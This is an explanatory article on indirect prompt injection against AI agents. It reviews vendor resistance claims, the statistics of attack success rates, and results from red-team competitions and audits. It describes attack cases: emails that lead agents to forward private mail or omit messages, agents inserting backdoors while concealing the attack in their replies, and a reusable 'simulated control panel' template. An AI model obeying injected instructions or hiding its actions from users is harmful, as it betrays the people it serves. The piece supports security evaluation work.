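# Independent tests of AI vendors' prompt injection claims

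## What do AI vendors claim about prompt injection, and who checks the claims?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker places instructions in text or images that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the term in 2022. The attack matters most for agents, models that use tools to act for a user, such as by reading mail, browsing the web or running code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other vendors publish claims about how well their agents resist it. Outside testers also test these agents, and the vendors pay some of the testers.

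### How the attack works

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant can access her mailbox through a connector, which is a link that lets it read from or act in another service. One message looks like a newsletter, but a paragraph near the bottom contains instructions for the assistant to forward her messages about a house purchase to an outside address and leave the newsletter out of the summary. If the model complies, a stranger receives her private messages and she sees nothing odd in the summary.

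*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public attack competition that included a similar case. A fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack shown in the paper, the agent did both, and the user saw an ordinary list of emails.

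The model is open to this because the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, says no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of privilege within that sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Vendors train their models to give a developer's instructions more weight than a stranger's, which makes the models less likely to obey the stranger but does not rule it out.

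Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for data. David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that overlooking the differences between the two attacks can undermine attempts at a fix. He says developers err by mixing their own instructions with untrusted content and then treating the model's answer as though a firm boundary had separated the two.

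The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can access. Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The inbox assistant has all three. Fogel considers the trifecta only a useful rule of thumb, since researchers have already shown attacks that work with just two of the conditions.

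The mailbox case is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in outside content and the user is the victim. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the developer's, as when a shopper talks a store's chatbot out of its refund policy. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the model's rules about what it may help with at all, such as its refusal to assist with weapons. People use these terms loosely, which spoils comparisons, because a jailbreak rate is a very poor measure of the risk to the mailbox's owner. The technology news site VentureBeat, for instance, praised Anthropic for publishing injection rates over repeated attempts, then presented jailbreak rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the equivalent that OpenAI had left out.

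### Model, safeguards, product

A claim of resistance may apply to the model alone, or to the model with safeguards such as classifiers that inspect incoming content or block actions. It may instead apply to the finished product, including its connectors, its permissions and the points at which it stops to ask the user.

A vendor can truthfully report very different figures for how well the same model resists prompt injection, depending on the test environment and whether safeguards are on. VentureBeat took the following figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the document in which a vendor reports safety and security tests of a model at release). When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a constrained coding environment,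 the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

Products add protections that testing the model alone doesn't cover. Google tells its Workspace customers that when Gemini finds malicious prompts in an email, it leaves that email out of the summary. OpenAI's confirmation policy requires its agents to get the user's approval before sending certain messages or making purchases. Permissions can matter more than either protection. An assistant that can read mail but not send it can't forward anything, even if an injection fools the model. A model that rarely fails can still do a lot of damage when it does, if the product gives it broad permissions.

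Some tests cover more than one layer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a feature of the company's coding agent in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs, the firm that ran the injection test, built its own browser connection for it, so the test did not involve the protections in the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model. But the headline result of zero comes from runs with the classifier switched on, so it measures the model plus one safeguard, in a setup that nobody sells in quite that form. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that another zero, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, also holds only with auto mode on.

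### The forms a claim takes

The most informative claims give an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Vendors often give a variant, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes one such claim in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with a single attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts.

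Other vendors report the share of attacks that failed rather than the share that succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model's resistance to indirect injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23%, which means that successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. The 99.79% figure comes from OpenAI's internal attacks. On Gray Swan's set, the same card reports that attackers have an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts.

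The meaning of a block rate also depends on what the safeguard was blocking. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode highlights that the classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human reviewers. In that study, the experimenters swapped a dangerous command into a permission prompt and recorded whether the person approved it. This was a good test of tired reviewers, but it included no prompt injection attacks.

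The boldest claim is that no attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Opus 5, or against two related models, in auto mode. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. The attack writers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them for the newer ones. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem is solved, but that he wanted more independent confirmation.

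Vendors also claim that new models improve on earlier ones. Anthropic's summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 tests said the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in agentic safety, "especially in prompt injection robustness". Such a claim is hard to judge without the earlier model's results, because a model can improve a great deal on a poor predecessor and still be easy to attack. Anthropic publishes attack success rates elsewhere. According to VentureBeat, Google described "increased resistance to prompt injections" in Gemini 3 and gave improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute rates for the different settings in which the model works.

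Finally, some vendor statements contain no numbers. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date" in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). The post announced a white paper, but a buyer can't check the phrase by itself. Other statements without numbers acknowledge the limits of defenses. Google wrote in a post about Workspace that indirect injection is not a problem that one solves and moves on from, which is arguably more useful to a customer than a more precise number.

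### Who does the checking

Outside checks differ in who pays for them, in what the tester can reach and in what the result can support.

| Kind of check | Who pays | Tester's access | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Sponsors, often vendors and governments, who put up prizes | A test version of the agent, with feedback on each attempt | How often a crowd of attackers succeeds against many models under the same rules |
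| Adaptive academic attack | Universities, grants or the researchers' employers | Often the full design of one defence, sometimes the model's internals | Whether that defence survives an attacker who adjusts to it |
| Hired audit | The vendor | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes a product before launch | Weaknesses within the agreed scope, or a rate on chosen scenarios |
| Government test | Taxpayers | Public products, plus whatever the vendor agrees to provide | The findings of a body that does not depend on the vendor for income |
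| Unpaid vulnerability disclosure | The finder or the finder's employer, though some vendors pay a reward afterwards | The product that any customer gets | That one attack worked on one version |
| Commercial benchmark | A security firm, usually one that sells related services | Models through their public interfaces | How models rank on that firm's scenarios |

In practice, these categories overlap. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. The UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it together with the vendors of some of the models under attack. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both government bodies received the full data. The organisers hid the models'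 names from the participants, but gave them more information than a real attacker would usually have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as the frequency of attacks in the world.

The same paper makes the case for adaptive attacks, citing 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues. Those researchers revised their attacks against each defence and got past defences whose makers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. A defence can look stronger than it is when it is tested on a fixed set of old attacks.

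Tests that a vendor commissions can produce results that reflect badly on it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that the AI company Perplexity commissioned before it launched its Comet browser. The auditors demonstrated four injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. The term "third-party testing" is usually applied both to a search for weaknesses like this one and to the measurement of an attack success rate, which is what Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs for.

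Unpaid testers can also have a stake in the result. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib also disclosed an indirect injection vulnerability in Comet, and they work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own browsing agent. PromptArmor's commercial benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, covers 22 models. Its success rates within five attempts range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor's business is assessing the risk of AI vendors, so it has a reason to find that the risk is real, but it publishes its margins of error, which many vendors do not.

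### An exploit and a rate

Nineteen days after Anthropic announced its zero result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), published an attack on the same product. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* shows that an ordinary request to summarise a website could end with an attacker's code running on the user's machine while Opus 5 was in auto mode. The attack worked in 60 to 80% of his runs, though he calls the sample small.

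The 80% and 0% figures come from different kinds of test. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeded, while Rehberger built one chain of steps for this particular target. His attack may also belong in a different category. On 30 August Willison accepted a reader's point that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website, and he renamed the case a "confused environment attack". The category matters for comparing the two results, though it may not matter to a user who ends up with a stranger's code on their laptop.

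A working exploit proves that a weakness exists, but not how often users will encounter it. Rehberger's 80% measures how reliably one attack works once somebody has found it. A rate estimates how often attacks succeed with a given set of scenarios, attacks, attempts and safeguards. It can be accurate and still miss an attack that works most of the time, if that attack was not in the set. Anthropic claimed that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against auto mode, and warned in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Rehberger's exploit is consistent with that claim, though it would refute a claim that no attack can succeed.

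## How is an attack success rate calculated, and what does it leave out?

An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers choose what to count in its numerator and denominator. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. A scenario is one test situation with a user's task, a place for the injected text and a harmful action for the attack to cause. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The success rate at k is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. When testers make exactly k attempts in every scenario, the rate per scenario is their estimate of the success rate at k.

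Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. The company used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts in each scenario. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, the per-attempt rates were nearly equal, at 0.56% in coding environments and 0.54% when the model operated a graphical interface. But the coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the graphical interface successes all came from one of 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded.

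The rate per scenario depends heavily on the number of attempts, since an extra attempt can raise it but never lower it. Anthropic's browser test allowed ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 81 scenarios, or 63%. Both figures are correct, and VentureBeat used the lower one in its headline, *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

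### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Under this formula, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 attempts (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) and a 98% chance after 392 attempts (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026).

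Real success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. In November 2025 Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks collected in a public competition. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the success rates from the chart as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. The table compares these rates with the formula and a simple invented model in which scenarios differ.

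| Attempts | Measured | Formula, every scenario at 4.7% | Invented model: 37% of scenarios never broken, the rest at 7.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula slightly overestimates the attack success rate at ten attempts. It predicts that attacks will succeed on almost the entire benchmark after a hundred attempts, but they failed on more than a third of it.

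The main reason is probably that 4.7% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Extra attempts help the attacker a lot where the chance of success is moderate and hardly at all where it is close to zero. The invented model in the last column fits the measurements well, but other mixtures would too, so it is not evidence that exactly 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable. The success rate at one attempt does not determine the rate at many attempts. If 4.7% of scenarios always broke and the others never did, for example, the rate would still be 4.7% at a hundred attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown quantity that follows a beta distribution, instead of as one fixed number.

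The attempts are also not independent. If a model has learned to ignore a trick, ten variations on it will tend to fail together, so they count as fewer than ten independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may do better than the formula predicts. Three published percentages are not enough to separate these effects from differences in difficulty.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same kind of gap as Opus 4.5. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 5, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts, while the formula gives about 38% for 15. So a reader can't calculate the rate for 15 attempts from the rate for one, and a vendor that publishes only one of them leaves out important information.

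The success rate also depends on which attacks went into the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 says Gray Swan selected attacks with high transfer, meaning they had worked on several models, not only the one they were written for. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* therefore describes the 4.7% as the success rate of a single "very strong" attack. An average attack would presumably succeed less often, but the card warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would likely succeed more often. Willison concluded that developers should design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will find a way through.

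### What a zero proves

The true success rate can be above zero even when every attack in a test fails. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no successes in 110 scenarios, the upper bound is about 2.7%, and with Anthropic's zero in 129 browser scenarios, it is about 2.3%.

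Such a result is still useful. If attackers could break 5% of scenarios like Anthropic's, a test of 129 scenarios would produce no successful attacks only about once in 750 runs. The evidence is much weaker for rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a test of 520 trials without a failure 59% of the time. Testers would need nearly 3,000 trials to bring that chance below 5%. Kaur is writing about harmful outputs in general, but the same arithmetic applies to injections.

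The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4.2%. The true bound is somewhere between the two. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 380 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 0.8%. Kaur calls this a first approximation, and ρ here is a guess, since nobody can estimate agreement within groups from a result that is all zeros.

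Scenarios can also be related, because attack writers reuse templates and ideas. Kaur applies the point strictly to adaptive attacks: an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or a fresh random seed.

A more basic problem is that testers pick their scenarios by hand. The 3/n bound applies to the population from which testers drew their trials at random, and no one draws injection scenarios at random from the world. Anthropic describes its 129 browser environments as curated, and chose them so that the model always sees the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing in one respect. But Kaur shows that finding no failures in one collection of scenarios puts no limit on the failure rate in another, unless we have reason to think the two are alike.

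### What a small rate means for a busy agent

Two companies could buy the same product on the basis of the same attack success rate and face very different risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each hostile document has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the first company's agents read 10,000 hostile documents in a year, it should expect about ten successful injections, and its chance of getting through the year without one is about 1 in 22,000. If the second company's agents read only 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%.

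A benchmark's attack success rate applies only to the hostile documents an agent reads, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. If one document in 100,000 is hostile, an agent that reads a million documents will encounter about ten attacks. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. Benchmarks cannot measure how many attacks a particular company will receive.

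A benchmark also doesn't reproduce how real attackers behave. Anthropic calls the threat model of its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises directly on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. That would make the real rate lower than the measured one. But real attackers also choose which attacks to send. Someone who has found one that works 80% of the time has no reason to keep sending average ones, and can put the better one on a public page or in thousands of mailboxes. The successes then arrive in a burst, which an expected total of ten a year doesn't show.

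An attack success rate measures how often an agent takes a harmful action in a simulated environment, not how likely a breach is. In a company, the same action might expose the payroll or do no harm, depending on the agent's permissions. To estimate the chance of a breach, a buyer would have to know the number and quality of the attacks, the agent's access, and any other controls. Most buyers know only the last two, and know them imperfectly.

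### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Testers use either a program or another model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A program checks what the agent did. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), which reports the competition behind the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, describes a scenario in which the attacker tries to overwrite another user's record. The program checks whether the agent called the record-writing tool with an ID other than the current user's. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5 also uses a program inside each environment. This method gives the same result for the same actions, but it detects only the kinds of success its author anticipated. If an agent leaks data by an unexpected route, the program may record the attack as failed.

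When success depends on the meaning of a text, testers usually ask a model to judge it. In the same competition, three models read the whole conversation and voted on whether it met the written criteria. Participants who lost the vote could appeal to a stronger model, and after that to a person at the UK's AI Security Institute. The judges still accepted some false successes. One task was to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and a participant passed by having it repeat a single French word, nearly identical in English, a hundred times.

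Anthropic used the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade its browser test of Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that this grader sometimes counts a failed attack as a success but almost never misses a successful one, so the published rate is more likely too high than too low.

The success rate can depend heavily on how strictly success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models and scored the answers in several ways. One method translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only four (2.7%) when a model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers looked at 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. These were jailbreaks, not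 injections, and checking an agent's actions would avoid this particular mistake. But testers must still decide whether an injection has succeeded when an agent begins a harmful task and then stops, or mentions the attacker's instruction without carrying it out.

A judge's errors can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. Write a for the true success rate, t for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

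t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge's errors on the first system are mostly false alarms (t = 90%, f = 30%), attacks on it appear to succeed 60% of the time. If its errors on the second are more often missed successes (t = 76%, f = 16%), the apparent rate is 46%. Using the same judge for every system and reporting its overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the rates comparable.

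False alarms matter most at the low rates that vendors now publish. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches every success but counts 0.5% of failed attacks as successes will report about 0.6%, six times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse, because one false alarm on any attempt is enough to count the scenario as broken.

### Retries and denominators

Retries can produce successes without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Meta's Llama 2. According to their stricter judge, none succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once when each was sent 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. They also found that the ranking of two jailbreak methods on the model Vicuna depended on how many answers each method was allowed. Under the original rules, one method scored 64% and the other 32%. After the researchers changed the number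 of answers allowed and reorganised the search so that each method had at most five candidate answers, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%.

Published comparisons sometimes hide a difference in the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The paper had kept the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but used only one response for the rival. Trying several settings can also act as a set of retries. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an attack with three templates against Mistral-7B. The best template succeeded on 69% of the requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

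An attack success rate depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator, as well as on how many retries the attacker gets. On its page about prompt injection defences, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards, counting only attacks that the model had encountered. Models take different routes through a website, and some never reach the malicious page. Counting every planted attack would have lowered the success rate in those cases, even though the model hadn't resisted anything. In its later test of Opus 5, Anthropic didn't have to choose between the two denominators because it kept only environments in which the model always sees the attack.

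Testers must also decide which model's answers to count. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, it reproduced the product's behaviour, in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. That is a sensible way to test the product, but the rate reported for Fable 5.1 then partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

The competition that Zou and colleagues describe produced three very different success rates, all of them correct. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. The average success rate per user session, in which a participant could make several attempts, was 12.7%. Participants caused each of the harmful behaviours at least once in every model, so the success rate by behaviour was 100%.

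## What did open attack competitions find?

In an open competition, anyone can attack a set of AI agents for prize money while the organisers record which attacks work. Gray Swan, the security firm whose benchmarks Anthropic and OpenAI quote, ran two large competitions that tested many vendors' models under the same rules. Participants successfully attacked every model in both, some far more often than others.

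### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the source of the 3.4%, 12.7% and 100% success rates above, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, attacking 22 models in 44 scenarios. The models are now several generations old, but the contest is still useful for comparing direct and indirect attacks. Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in the data that its tools returned. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%.

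| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopt an objective that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | no figure |

The gap between direct and indirect attacks appears in all three categories that allow a comparison, so the mix of categories doesn't explain it. The choice of scenarios might explain part of it, because Gray Swan (2025) set different goals for the two kinds of attack, and the indirect goals may have been easier. Still, a vendor's low attack success rate against hostile users is weak evidence about how its agent will handle a hostile email.

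Gray Swan also published a success rate for each model, counting direct and indirect attacks together. The rates ran from 1.47% of chats for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The lowest rate for a model from a company other than Anthropic was 2.41%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Seven of the 22 models appear only under code names because the labs asked for anonymity.

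Skilled attackers could still break models with low average attack success rates. The top five participants each recorded 924 unique breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break means one model beaten in one scenario, a person who beat 21 models in all 44 scenarios would score exactly 924.

The organisers then turned the attacks into the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Anthropic later reported the 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. They filtered the winning attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which left 4,700. They ran these against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attack made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks did so in nearly all of them for most models. These rates are much higher than the contest's 3.4% because the benchmark contains only attacks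 that had already worked on at least one model.

The organisers planned a private leaderboard for the benchmark so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks. But Gray Swan gave the labs that co-sponsored the contest the full set of contest attacks. A sponsor's later score on the benchmark may therefore partly reflect tuning to those attacks.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

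Gray Swan's later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dropped direct attacks and added the condition that the agent's reply must not reveal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved ordinary tools such as email and shopping, 15 involved coding, and eight had the model operate a graphical interface. In each scenario, the attacker controlled the text in one fixed place, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The model then had one turn to respond, during which it could use its tools several times.

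The harmful action always resembled the agent's assigned task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor. This makes the attack harder to spot than a request unrelated to the task. The organisers gave the models random names that differed between participants, so nobody could choose a target by its reputation.

The organisers used two checks to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, then a language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the reply concealed the attack. Every score had to exceed 7, a threshold the organisers chose from experience with earlier contests and did not tune on this one. Seven scenarios used only the program, so they did not test concealment, and two used only the scores for the reply.

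The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates would be higher if they counted every harmful action, whether or not the reply passed the second judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of replies passed, which suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts (0.5% divided by 24%). The rate of harmful actions is more relevant where the harm is irreversible, such as money sent to a stranger, because an honest summary afterwards can't undo it.

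The overall success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, a participant tries an attack in a chat, reads the agent's response, and can submit the attack to the judges if it seems to have worked. The 8,648 successful attacks are 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The published rates use chats, which is better because the rate per submission mostly measures how well people recognise their own successes. But chats also include rough drafts and idle probes that a serious attacker might never send.

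Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. At a uniform 0.5% success rate, they would be expected to break about 30 scenarios. The successes were instead concentrated in a few scenarios, as in Anthropic's own tests, although uneven effort by participants may partly explain this. The average rate may therefore greatly overstate or understate the risk for a company that deploys the agent on one task.

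The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 4.8% with ordinary tools to 3.1% with a graphical interface and 2.5% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to break because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble vendors' safety training material. If so, the more artificial scenarios make models look weaker than they would be in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's position is largely due to the graphical interface, where attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time.

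A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the 13 models, higher scores on that test correlated only weakly with lower attack success rates (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did better, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

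### How far the Arena's rates can be trusted

The contest's rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the attackers knew more than a real attacker usually would and because vendors, at the organisers' request, switched off the classifiers and filters that normally protect some of the models. The rates therefore describe the models rather than the products people buy. But the contest allowed only one turn, so it did not test attackers who can watch the agent's response and escalate.

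All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 ran without extended thinking, so that models capable of it would have no advantage over the others. In a later experiment, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without, so thinking may help a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate even with thinking on. The contest tested Opus 4.5 only with thinking off, though many customers use it with thinking on.

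Effort was also uneven. Participants could switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the attack success rates, because most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers each, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the results by the US government's CAISI, recommends such contests as a way to inform users about the risks of different models. Dziemian and colleagues caution that the absolute rates do not measure how secure a model would be in real use.

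The Arena's models are also no longer the newest. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, announced quarterly updates with new scenarios and current models. In July 2026, OpenAI stated in *GPT-Red* that its latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests could no longer show much difference between the models.

### Which attacks work on other models

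After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues sampled 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models, plus two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

| Model that the attack had first beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (a repeat on the same model) | 44–81% |
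| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 thus worked on many other models, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The 44–81% is more striking because attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Dziemian's article goes further and says that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. That is plausible, but the sample contained only 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5.

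A vendor can report an excellent score for a strong model tested on attacks that have only beaten weaker ones. Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of the 2,679 attacks, but only 337 of them came from successes against Claude models, fewer than the 344 that came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The origin of the attacks can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. The sampled attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. The sample included 344 attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none that they had developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which put the older model at a disadvantage. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 344 had worked again, leaving them out would only lower the older model's rate to about 37%.

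Some attacks also worked in many scenarios with small changes of wording. The researchers grouped successful attacks by similarity of meaning, which they measured by converting each attack into a list of numbers. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks presented the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel, so that the attacker's text looked like privileged commands.

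The paper calls these attacks universal, which is a little strong. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 possible pairings, and 63 attacks can have covered at most a third of them. The template is still a serious problem for defenders, because someone who has it needs little skill to adapt it to a new target.

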